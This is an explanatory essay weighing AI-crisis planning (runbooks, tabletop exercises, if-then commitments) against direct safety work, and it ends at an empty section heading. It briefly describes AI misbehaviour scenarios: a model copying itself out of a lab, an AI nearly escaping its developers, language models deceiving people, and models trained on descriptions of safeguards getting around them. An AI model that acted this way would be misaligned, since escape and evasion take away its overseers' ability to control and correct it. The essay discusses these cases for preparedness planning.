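# Planning for an AI crisis or doing safety work now: how to weigh the hours

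## What crunch-time planning is and what work it displaces

Crunch-time planning means deciding in advance what to do in an AI crisis, or in the short, intense period that many people in AI safety expect just before or during the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The result can be as short as a page of phone numbers or as long as a book. Either way, the planning takes hours, and the people who can do it well usually have other safety work to do.

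A governance researcher with 40 free hours could write a runbook, which is a list of tasks, owners and contacts for her organisation to follow when a specific event happens, such as a leading lab announcing that it has lost control of a model. Or she could finish a policy paper on how governments should inspect large training runs. The runbook may save days when they matter most, but it will go unused if the event never happens or takes a form she didn't foresee. The paper might change a draft law in the meantime, though policy papers often have no effect.

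### Crunch time

In 2021 the writer Eli Tyre asked how people in AI alignment could prepare for the last few months or years before transformative AI, assuming that most alignment work would happen then. Tyre mostly suggested ways for people to prepare themselves, such as learning the relevant fields early, getting quick at picking up new AI tools, and finding out how much rest keeps them most productive.

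In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023), Rose Hadshar defines crunch time more exactly, as a period when important decisions that people can still influence bunch together. The decisions she has in mind are those that affect how transformative AI turns out. Some matter more than others, and some are easier to influence, depending on who you are and whom you can reach. Nobody knows how many of these decisions lie ahead, when they will come, or whether they will bunch together or spread out. One reader of the post gave examples, including whether to deploy a particular model on a particular day, whether to reveal that a capability exists, and how to react when an AI behaves badly.

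A bar chart can give a rough picture of crunch time. Each bar is one month's total, found by multiplying each decision's importance by how easy it is to influence and adding up the results. Crunch time appears as a tall bar or a run of them. Some people can influence a given decision more easily than others, so a civil servant's tall bars may fall in different months from those of an engineer at an AI company.

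Crunch time may never come. Hadshar points out that the most important decisions may already be behind us, or that people's influence may decline gradually as humanity loses power. Important decisions could also come in several bunches with quiet periods in between. A crunch time might last a day or five years, and might involve one actor making one decision or thousands of actors making thousands. It might also pass unnoticed. Someone whose probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65% has a signal to act on, but if it hovers at 48% indefinitely, they have no such signal even if crunch time has begun. The key facts may be known only inside one lab. In 2023 Hadshar had seen no work on the concrete signs that would mark the start of such a period.

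A plan that begins "when crunch time starts" requires somebody to declare that it has started, and people could argue about that for weeks. A plan tied to an observable event, such as the theft of a model's weights, works whether or not the event is part of a larger crunch. Hadshar favours actors having "plans in drawers" for various high-impact events, partly because those events could also occur without a single crunch.

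### What planning produces

The crunch-time plan that takes the least work is a personal checklist of whom to call, which projects to drop, and where to be. One person can write it in a day.

A runbook does the same for an organisation. In *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* (2026), the policy writer who posts as davekasten argues that every AI organisation should have a runbook of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in American life. (February 2020 was the last month before Covid-19 took over politics.) The organisation should update the runbook twice a year and be ready to start on it immediately. davekasten expects most organisations to guess the wrong crisis, but thinks an imperfect plan is still better than none. A team can also use its runbook to find gaps in its present work, by asking what it will wish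 it had done before the crisis.

Other products involve more people. The hours below are order-of-magnitude guesses for a small organisation, based on headcount multiplied by time. For example, a tabletop exercise with 12 players for four hours and two organisers for a week each takes about 130 hours.

| Product | What it is | Rough cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Personal checklist | One person's first steps in a crisis | 8 |
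| Runbook | An organisation's tasks, owners and contacts for a named event | 40, plus updates |
| Tabletop exercise | A discussion-based rehearsal in which participants play roles in an unfolding scenario | 100 to 200 |
| Book-length scenario | A detailed story of how events might run, with its assumptions argued | Thousands |
| If-then commitment | A promise, made in advance, to take a stated action once a stated threshold is crossed | Tens to draft; far more to keep |

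An if-then commitment is quick to draft, but keeping it requires tests that can detect when a model has crossed the threshold, and an institution willing to act on the results even when doing so requires a significant sacrifice.

The longest item in the table takes several hundred times as much time as the shortest, so whether planning is worth the time depends on the kind of planning. A day spent on a checklist could easily be worthwhile for someone for whom a year spent on a scenario would not be.

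The event could also be a financial crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a set of notes for a strategy summit held that October, begins with the chance that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that major funders of AI safety have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could reduce the field's own budget. One commenter was interested in preparing for such a crash. A runbook for it would overlap very little with one for a stolen model.

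### The work it displaces

Direct work is the present business of the field. It divides into alignment research, governance work and field-building.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to check whether they do. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) identifies it as one of the themes in the projects offered by four training programmes.

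Governance work deals with the laws, standards and agreements under which companies and states build AI. Some of it is research. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines several trajectories for AI development, finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, and calls for work on the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reported that day-to-day governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos, briefs and reports.

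Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a typical case, in which fellows each carried out a governance research project under an expert's guidance from January to April. Several were new to their subject.

Planning and direct work overlap in places. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is built around scenarios, and people would want the power to halt AI development in place before a crisis. A workable test is whether the product would be useful if the crisis never came. A paper that improves next year's law would be, so the hours spent on it count as direct work. Hours spent on a call list for the night of a disaster count as planning, because the list is useful only if the disaster happens. Some products would help whether or not a crisis comes, and for those the conflict over hours mostly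 disappears.

### Opportunity cost and the marginal hour

The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of the best other use of that hour. For the governance researcher, the opportunity cost of working on the runbook is the value of the paper, or of anything better she could do with the time, and it depends little on her salary.

Planning can be useful and still not be the best use of the next hour. It would be hard to argue that a runbook is worth nothing, but someone deciding whether to spend another hour on it has to compare that with another hour on the paper. This distinction came up in the comments on davekasten's post. One reader praised the post but wondered whether now was the time to go out and push for policies. Someone replied that the moment was good for advocacy, but that they expected at least one bigger shock and recommended doing both. That is good advice for planning a year,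 but it doesn't help anyone decide how to spend a particular afternoon.

That requires knowing the value of the marginal hour, which is the next hour added to an activity, rather than the average value of the hours already spent on it. Suppose the first ten hours on the runbook yield 60 units of value, because they produce the contact list and settle who decides what. The next ten yield 25, the ten after that 10, and the last ten 5. The finished runbook is worth 100 units, or an average of 2.5 an hour. Suppose the paper yields a steady 2 units an hour, or 80 over the week. If she spends 20 hours on the runbook and 20 on the paper, she gets 85 units from the first and 40 from the second, for a total of 125. If she compared only the averages, she would spend all 40 hours on the runbook and get 100. The figures are invented, but plans often follow this pattern, because the early hours cover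 the obvious gaps and the later ones go to polishing.

Real work doesn't divide this evenly. If half a paper is worth nothing and she will never get back to it, her choice is between 100 units and 80, and she should spend the whole week on the runbook. If the paper is nearly done, it may be the better choice, because nobody can read it until it is finished, and so its last ten hours could be worth more than all the earlier ones. If she can finish it next month at no loss, she can still split the week.

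The two kinds of work also support each other. davekasten notes that a runbook works best for people who already have relationships with officials and their staff, and that the hard work of preparing policy ideas still has to be done. An instruction to "send the committee our proposal" is useless without a proposal. An hour spent writing the proposal can therefore make the runbook more useful, and a comparison that treats the two only as competing uses of time leaves out that benefit.

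### How scarce the hours are

The newest published estimate of the field's size is "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from advanced AI, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A 2025 count found 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. Qureshi thinks that figure may be too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident from knowing the organisations that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, which is one risk among several. He adds that newer estimates exist but are unpublished. The estimates differ largely because they define the field differently. For example, only some definitions include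 an academic who works on robustness without calling it safety.

For comparison, Qureshi notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

If "a few thousand" means 3,000 people, and each works 1,800 hours a year, the field has 5.4 million hours a year. A week of planning by all of them would take 120,000 hours. That is only a little over 2% of the total, but it equals a year of full-time work by 67 people, nearly twice the staff of METR, the nonprofit that independently tests what the leading AI models can do. METR had 35 people in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report of a Business Insider interview. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in the interview that the organisation could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage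 of people, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) also identifies access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety work, and suggests the staff of IT consulting firms as a possible reserve.

Senior researchers' hours are scarcer than junior researchers' hours. The organisations that MATS interviewed had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, and each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number well. When a senior researcher spends a day in a tabletop exercise, the field may also lose the work of several juniors who are stuck without guidance that day. It loses much less when a new fellow spends the day there, though a new fellow is also less likely to know whom to call in a crisis.

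Qureshi argues that because the field is so small, each additional person can make a bigger difference. That is a reason to value an hour of direct work highly, but it doesn't show that planning should get fewer hours. The same reasoning applies to any neglected activity, and planning, which has no category in the 2025 count, may be the more neglected of the two.

### Three answers

People who agree on all of these definitions still disagree about how the researcher should use her 40 hours. Some think she should finish the paper, because work on alignment, governance and field-building takes years to produce results, and no plan can make up for its absence in a crisis. Others think she should write the runbook, because a few dozen hours is a small amount of time to give up to prepare for a moment when nobody will have time to think. A third group expects AI systems to do most of the safety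 work themselves, late and fast, and thinks her hours are most useful if they help people direct that work when the time comes.

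## The view that direct work should come first

People who would tell the governance researcher to finish her paper think a plan for an AI crisis is mostly a guess about a situation nobody can describe yet. They think direct work does good in many more possible futures. Hardly anyone defends this position at length, so readers have to piece together the case for it from scattered statements.

The largest parts of the case for putting direct work first come from three people. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why he opposes fixing a company's actions in advance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that a few months of news had made many governance strategies obsolete. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of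 AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, attacked the hope that a small AI disaster will win the public over. The rest comes from forum posts and their comments. Shah does plan for the problems he expects in the next few years, and Lintz wanted people to make new plans, so neither would accept the whole case.

### Too many possible crises

People in the field already ask each other to prepare for at least four different crises. One reader of davekasten's checklist memo described a wave of hacking. In this scenario, somebody releases an open model within three to twelve months that can find a weakness in a computer system and build a working attack without human help. Attackers then rush to strike while most targets are still undefended. The reader thought the ransomware, blackmail and stolen passwords might cause a recession, and that some governments might join in because attacks would be hard to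 trace. Another commenter feared that officials would see the episode as a security problem and neglect the concern that AI systems might pursue aims their developers never intended.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* calls for preparing for a world in which AI disappoints. Its author, writing when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, expected the bubble to burst by 2027. After a crash, the author argues, people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI, and safety advocates would need allies among groups they have mostly ignored, as well as people trained in civil disobedience. Some readers doubted that a crash would change much, because the surviving companies would have cheap computing power and Microsoft or Amazon could rescue the losers. One reader put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

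The same author considered planning for a warning shot, meaning a smaller AI disaster that alerts people to a larger one, and called it "dicey". Nobody knows when or how a warning shot will come. An AI able to cause a convincing disaster would already be changing the world in ways that are hard to prepare for. Even after a disaster, the industry could find money and political support for supposedly safer versions of AI, and a near-catastrophe doesn't reliably lead to sensible action. But nobody knows when a market crash will come either, so the author's preference for planning around one depends mostly on the belief that a crash is likely and that the industry would be weak at the time.

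An engineered pandemic is another candidate, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* analyses alongside military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a fourth crisis, in which an AI becomes smarter than its engineers expected and very nearly escapes.

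A team preparing for one of these would do little of the work needed for the others:

| Crisis | First practical task | What officials would probably hear demands for |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of AI-enabled hacking | Repair exposed systems | Limits on open models |
| An AI market crash | Keep safety groups funded and staffed | Restraints on companies while they are weak |
| An engineered pandemic | Contain the outbreak and trace any part AI played in it | Limits on models' biological abilities |
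| An AI acting against its developers | Find and shut down every copy | A halt to training stronger models |

As an invented example, suppose the researcher thinks the next AI crisis has a 30% chance of being a hacking wave, 20% a market crash, 15% an AI acting against its developers and 10% an engineered pandemic. That leaves 25% for something she hasn't thought of. If she writes a runbook for a hacking wave, it has a 30% chance of covering the crisis that happens.

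She then adds details to her runbook, assuming that the attackers use an open model (60% likely, given a hacking wave), that Congress rather than the White House leads the response (50%), and that private companies take most of the damage (70%). If these are independent, the chance that the whole runbook fits is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 6%. Each assumption is at least as likely to be right as wrong, but together they cut the original 30% chance by four-fifths. She could write a version for every combination, but four crises with three yes-or-no details each would require 32 runbooks. At 40 hours each, they would take 1,280 hours, about 70% of a working year.

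A defender of planning would object that this calculation treats a plan as useless unless all of it fits the crisis. A contact list and a rule about who makes decisions are useful in nearly any crisis. In the earlier example, the first ten hours on the runbook produced those items and were worth 60 units, while the other 30 hours added 40. Suppose the early items would work in 90% of crises and the later ones in only 6%. If a crisis comes, the first ten hours are worth 54 units and the next 30 only 2.4. Spending those 30 hours on the paper instead would yield 60. So the large number of possible crises is a good reason to stop planning after ten hours, but not to skip it altogether.

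A plan can also go unused because people can't agree that the event it describes has happened. Elmore writes that several warning shots have already failed because even the experts disagreed about what was going on. ChatGPT worked as a warning shot for her because she had already thought about what a talking computer would imply, so she knew at once what to make of it. A commenter on her post called the idea of a warning shot circular, since in practice the term means whatever event would convince the speaker. Some people, for instance, had dismissed deception by language models as theoretical and said they would care once a model deceived someone without managing to do real harm.

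Elmore would rather teach the public to recognise many kinds of danger than try to predict particular scenarios. That is an argument for direct work, though she also concedes that thinking ahead was decisive in her own case.

### Plans go out of date

Lintz published his post on 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It lists seven recent developments:

- Many people in the field had come to expect AGI within about five years.
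- Trump had replaced an administration more open to regulating AI.
- OpenAI's o1 model had shown that a model can give better answers if it spends more computing power on each one.
- The Chinese company DeepSeek had matched o1 at much lower cost and published most of its methods.
- OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.
- AI companies seemed likely to keep their best models in-house for longer.
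- The risk of extinction had largely dropped out of mainstream news about AI.

Lintz thought these changes together made many governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones. He believed that many people in governance had been preparing for business as usual, and in particular for another Democratic administration. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, he gives less weight to work with the EU and the UK, appeals to the American left, and any national law modelled on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. Strategies that relied on a long American lead over China also looked weak, since he now put the lead at roughly three to twelve months rather than the commonly assumed two years. A crisis runbook written in mid-2024 would probably have listed the wrong officials and the wrong arguments for persuading them.

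Technical advice can become outdated just as fast. Shah gave an example in the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted developers to add more alignment research to the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They hoped this would make the model better at helping with alignment. By the time of the interview, opinion had nearly reversed, and people wanted to filter that text out. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious AI may learn to behave the same way, and one trained on detailed descriptions of its developers' safeguards may get around them more easily.

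The philosopher Toby Ord calls the underlying difficulty nearsightedness, meaning that when a threat is far off, we see much less of it and of the best way to meet it.

However, most of what Lintz declared obsolete was direct work: policy proposals, coalitions and draft agreements that people had spent years on. The researcher's paper on inspecting training runs could go out of date too, and a 40-hour runbook takes much less work to replace than a research programme. People may also disagree about what has gone out of date. One commenter told Lintz that the past year had been evidence against many of his claims, since open models had moved closer to the best closed ones and researchers outside the companies were often better placed than those inside. Lintz said he might add some caveats.

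Regular updates help, but they also take time. Suppose a runbook loses a fifth of its remaining usefulness every six months, so that 41% is left after two years. If five hours of work every six months restores it, upkeep adds 20 hours to the original 40 over those two years. davekasten would like organisations to update more often than twice a year, but doubts that they will until they let their own AI systems read staff messages and revise the runbook automatically.

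Another remedy is to plan only for the near future, as Shah's team already does. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* highlighted a passage in which he says that the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, rather than trying to foresee every problem on the way to superhuman AI. It asks which problems might become important given the abilities it expects models to have, and tries to be ready for those. If it isn't ready, the options include slowing down, pausing and going to governments. Another commenter worried that this gives false comfort, because a team that plans from current models may not see the serious alignment problems coming if they appear only after AI has changed in some basic way. That objection also applies to direct work on current models, and Shah says that success in aligning them is weak evidence about later ones.

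### Work that pays off without a crisis

In October 2021, someone asked on an effective altruism forum whether it was crunch time yet and, if so, who could help. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good.) A safety researcher answered that it was not, and advised newcomers to follow a normal plan, such as getting into the best AI doctoral programme they could, learning how to do research, and then working on safety. The researcher would much rather have "significantly better help in 5 or 10 years" than poor help immediately, but added that some other safety researchers, probably fewer than half, would say crunch time had come or was very close.

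A second reply cited what organisations were doing with their money and advice. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was still making grants in several fields. 80,000 Hours ranked biological risks as high as AI alignment. The Future of Life Institute was using a large donation to fund doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, which would be an odd use of the money if the institute expected the decisive months to come soon.

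The reasoning behind this advice still has some merit. Training makes a person more useful whether or not a crisis comes, whereas most of a runbook's value depends on one. In the earlier example, ten hours on the paper are worth 20 units either way. The first ten hours on the runbook are worth 54 if a crisis comes and perhaps nothing otherwise, so they are worth more than the paper only if the researcher puts the chance of a crisis above 37%. This calculation favors the paper by treating its value as certain.

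Timing has weakened the case for the advice. A student who took it and began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2022 would finish in 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that Paul Christiano, who previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. The 2022 student might finish just in time, but someone who follows the same advice today won't be ready until 2031 or later. Lintz already thought in early 2025 that people should be able to explain how their work would have an effect within a few years. He argued that even someone who saw only a 30% chance of AGI within four years might reasonably prioritize that case.

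Field-building also has diminishing returns. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the MATS training programme rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. An extra hour spent attracting applicants probably adds less than it did in 2021. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (Clay, 2025) cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who considered leadership, policy expertise and media work more neglected than research talent. A planner could argue that crisis planning is also more neglected than research talent.

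Some preparation is also useful whether or not a crisis comes. A commenter on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* speculated that many groups of two to four people could get far more done if they had enough trust and shared understanding of their goals, and that it would be good to build these before crunch time. People mostly build that kind of trust by working together on ordinary projects. This is a strong argument for direct work, since a team that has written three papers together may be better prepared for an emergency than one that has written a plan for working together.

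*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* describes the start of crunch time as a possible signal to stop improving one's position and start aiming for direct effects. The 2021 advice made sense for people who believed the signal was years away. It is less useful to someone who can't tell whether the signal has already come.

### The opening may already be here

Preparing for a future moment of political attention makes little sense if the moment has already arrived. Commenters on the checklist memo raised this possibility, and one said the present certainly felt like January 2020. Another compared political attention to a fire hose, saying people need to decide where to point it before somebody turns it on because there will be no time to aim then. A third asked what would follow if it was already on.

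Several posts argue that people should act now. *Shift resources to advocacy now* urges AI governance groups to move staff from research to advocacy without waiting for a better moment. A commenter on that post who had talked with Republican congressional staff reported that even in 2025 the staff weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly, and says now is the best opportunity to turn that distrust into policy.

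*Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly concludes that policymakers shouldn't wait for a warning shot, because it is quite plausible that none will ever produce an adequate response. *Warning shots*, an essay written after the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), suggests that lesser events and public statements can be enough to shift political will. It also warns that a single AI incident could kill everyone, with no guarantee of a milder one first.

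One commenter on the memo replied that people should do both. Another doubted that the real opening had arrived, and gave the 1929 stock market crash, the invasion of Poland, Pearl Harbor and Sputnik as examples of real openings. By that standard, the opening would come only when governments treated AI as a threat on the scale of the Soviet Union and mobilised accordingly. The commenter also noted that the New Deal came three and a half years after the 1929 crash. That delay slightly weakens the case for planning, because people who have three and a half years to write a policy don't need to have it ready in advance.

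Much of the writing on warning shots criticises waiting for a disaster, which is different from preparing for one. Someone can push for a law this year and also spend a day planning what to do if a model escapes. According to the page on warning shots from If Anyone Builds It, warnings will probably be unclear, but they will help far more if people start preparing now.

If the opening to influence policy is here, working on her paper may be the wrong choice for the researcher too. She would do more good by taking the proposals she already has to congressional staff. One practical test is whether officials who ignored her last year now answer her calls. If they do, she can leave both the runbook and the paper for a week.

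### Plans that do harm

So far the complaint has been that planning wastes time. A plan can also leave an organisation worse off than no plan would, because people trust it too much or because it commits them to the wrong response.

Overconfidence can affect a whole field. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* complains that leading safety people took positions advising institutions on making AI safe, on the assumption that models would rapidly become generally useful. It argues that if a crash proves that assumption wrong, those positions will be worth much less. Detailed scenarios can also cause overconfidence, because a vivid story is easy to mistake for a likely one. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments, working through scenarios led experts to assign too much probability to too many of them. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI organisations with runbooks become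 overconfident, so the danger for them is still a reasonable guess.

The evidence about commitments is better. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah objects to companies binding themselves with promises, which he calls tying themselves to the mast. If a company had promised in 2023 to put more alignment research into its pretraining data, it would now have to choose between breaking its word and training its models in a way that many safety researchers think is harmful. Even a promise that sounds good can go wrong. A company might promise to share information with outside evaluators, then find that its tests of whether models help with biological weapons had produced dangerous material that some evaluators couldn't keep secure.

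His interviewer answered that companies have good reasons to make promises. A promise can protect a company against later temptation, and it lets competitors know what to expect. Outsiders also need something specific to demand, because they can't hold a company to a vague promise to do the right thing.

Shah's main reply was that such promises don't hold. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, freely used the language of commitment. Later versions weakened that language, and the third, which came out after the recording, mostly dropped the word "commitment". Shah thinks the weaker wording is an improvement. He works at Google and trusts it more because it is so cautious about what it promises. According to a summary by his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Shah wants the safety community to stop chasing commitments and put its effort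 into expert oversight, faster progress in AI governance and practical research.

If companies drop promises that become inconvenient, a bad commitment does less damage than Shah's first objection implies. A good one also gives less protection, so the hours people spend drafting and lobbying for it achieve less than they appear to. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, but it matters much less for a runbook, since its owners can change it whenever they like.

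A runbook can still cause harm if people use it at the wrong moment. davekasten admits that an organisation that wrongly announces a crisis could make officials less willing to listen to others in the field, though he expects most organisations to act too late rather than too early. He also says that choosing Iraq as an enemy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a bad response that came from old habits of thought. An organisation can reduce the danger by writing down when not to use the plan and naming someone with the authority to abandon it, each of which takes an hour at most.

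### Which kinds of planning the arguments count against

Direct work can pay off even if no crisis comes, and the political opening may already be here. Both points count against all crisis planning, but they are weak reasons to skip a one-day checklist and strong reasons not to write a book-length scenario.

The number of possible crises is an argument only against detailed plans, such as 32 runbooks or one long story in which every step has to come true. It barely weakens the case for a contact list. The risk that plans go out of date also counts mainly against detailed scenarios and runbooks that nobody updates, although it counts equally against direct work that depends on who holds office. The danger of a wrong response applies to binding promises and to scenarios that readers come to treat as forecasts, but not to a contact list, which commits nobody to anything.

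## The view that planning is cheap insurance

When davekasten asks people in AI policy what they will do once a crisis makes AI the country's top issue, they have no specific answer. They guess that they would fly to Washington, talk to everyone they know there and argue for good policies. In his checklist memo, he admits that he hadn't finished a plan for his own job either. People who favour planning think a few dozen hours would produce a much better plan. They compare those hours to the premium on a household's fire insurance, a small, certain cost that protects against a large, uncertain one.

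### No time to think

Many people in AI policy assume that a crisis will eventually make politicians willing to pass strong measures, and that the field's good ideas will then be adopted. davekasten expects the crisis too, but doubts that good ideas will be adopted on their own merits. He distinguishes an ordinary mode of American security policy from an extraordinary one, in which he argues nobody has time to think. Officials rapidly apply what they learned in earlier research or jobs, so ideas have to be worked out before the crisis to be of use.

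All three of davekasten's examples come from recent American history. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government turned existing reports on reforming intelligence and law enforcement into law, which he tentatively calls good. It also picked Iraq as an enemy based on history, which he calls bad. In the 2008 financial crisis, Ben Bernanke, the head of the Federal Reserve, had studied financial panics and the Great Depression as an academic. His partners, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, knew the markets and had extensive contacts. In 2020, Anthony Fauci drew on 30 years of fighting epidemics and building relationships in government. davekasten declines to say how well that went.

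These cases are good evidence that officials use what is ready, but weaker evidence that doing so helps, because by davekasten's account one prepared response was bad and another was only perhaps good. The cases also support the argument that the governance researcher should finish her paper, because Bernanke brought years of research to the crisis, which is closer to direct work than to a 40-hour runbook. The reports on intelligence reform are closest to what davekasten wants organisations to write.

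Expertise also doesn't guarantee that governments will listen. One commenter on the memo recalled economists saying in 2008 how many times bigger the stimulus needed to be. The government didn't enlarge it, and a slow recovery followed. The same commenter said that in 2020 the government lifted only some of the restrictions that were slowing down vaccines.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present and may become possible only after a crisis. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, draws on the 2008 financial crisis, which they found mainly gave more power to existing bodies such as central banks, finance ministries and the G20. Countries that had no part in the negotiations had the new rules imposed on them. The same could happen to unprepared governments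 and companies after an AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues say crises often produce rules of some kind, but they don't claim that the rules are reliably good. They think the quality of the rules depends heavily on earlier preparation.

Their account of WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, is less one-sided than that conclusion, because it supports prevention and quick improvisation as much as response planning. Within a day the attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It encrypted files at over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. A plan for sending out that advice would have helped. But the attackers used a known software flaw, so routine patching could have prevented the damage. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening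 by buying a domain name.

### Working back from the checklist

davekasten's other argument for a runbook, that it exposes gaps in an organisation's present work, would hold even if no crisis ever came.

Suppose the researcher writes down three tasks for the day a leading lab announces that it has lost control of a model. She will call the staff of the relevant Senate committee, send them a bill giving inspectors access to the lab, and offer them an engineer who can explain the problem. Then she checks whether she could do any of this tomorrow. She knows nobody on the committee's staff. Her paper has plenty of arguments but no legal text, and the only suitable engineer she knows works for that lab. She now has three things to fix, and the first two would be worth fixing even if no lab ever lost control of a model.

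RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term "no regret" for investments that benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. A treaty draft can be one of these. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft was useful even without a disaster, because governments had a text to work from when political positions shifted.

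But the researcher could find her three gaps in an afternoon, without finishing the runbook, so this argument mostly supports the first few hours of planning. Filling the gaps takes much longer, especially getting to know congressional staff, and that work takes time away from research with or without a checklist.

A checklist built around political access could also steer people towards lobbying and away from slower technical work, though it doesn't have to. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containing an AI that has escaped human oversight requires advances in technical safety research. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Someone who works backwards from that crisis will end up with a list of research projects.

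### Prevention and response

The researcher's runbook is one organisation's plan. A broader argument is that AI safety policy as a whole focuses on preventing disasters and neglects what people should do if prevention fails.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines leading AI companies' safety policies, which focus on what a company will check before releasing a model and how it will limit the model's use. They give much less guidance to a regulator, cloud provider or power company that needs to know what the others will do in an emergency. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a lab but fails to make itself more capable, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Current policies have no explicit trigger for that situation, so companies and officials might first discuss it while it was happening.

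Mengesha blames incentives. A company that slows down or keeps people on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also like to keep their options open, and publishing a trigger rules some out.

Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk, and asks where additional effort would do the most good. As an invented example, suppose safeguards work 99% of the time and the world depends on them 100 times. The chance of at least one failure is 63%. If researchers halve the failure rate, that chance falls to 39%. If planners instead halve the damage from each failure, the chance stays at 63%. Either change would halve the expected damage, but when thousands of people already work on prevention and very few on response, the planners may need fewer hours than the researchers to achieve it.

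It is unclear how neglected response is. Mengesha supports the claim that it is neglected with a diagram and citations, but doesn't count hours or budgets. China has done more than the argument might suggest. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that its national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover everything from preparation to recovery. Even so, Zhang and colleagues want more prevention. They compare AI emergencies to fires and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes.

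Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* that many ordinary organisations have crisis plans they have already tested in exercises and real cyberattacks, but that few have updated them for AI. Adding a few pages to a working plan takes much less time than writing a new one.

The best-known document with "playbook" in its title is mostly about prevention too. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divides loss of control into three degrees:

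- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

For the near term, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where organisations deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it may do without approval. For example, an AI that drafts reports on a power grid doesn't need to be able to switch off a substation. Such limits can work even when nobody knows exactly what the system can do.

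Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time, because companies and governments will gain money or strategic advantage by giving AI systems more access. Eventually a system will have enough capability and access that one serious fault could lead to loss of control. The fault could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction, which researchers can't rule out even if they solve misalignment. They therefore want several layers of protection. Emergency response plans are one of six measures they list, along with threat modelling, rules on acceptable deployment, testing before release, technical controls and monitoring.

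### What an international response would take

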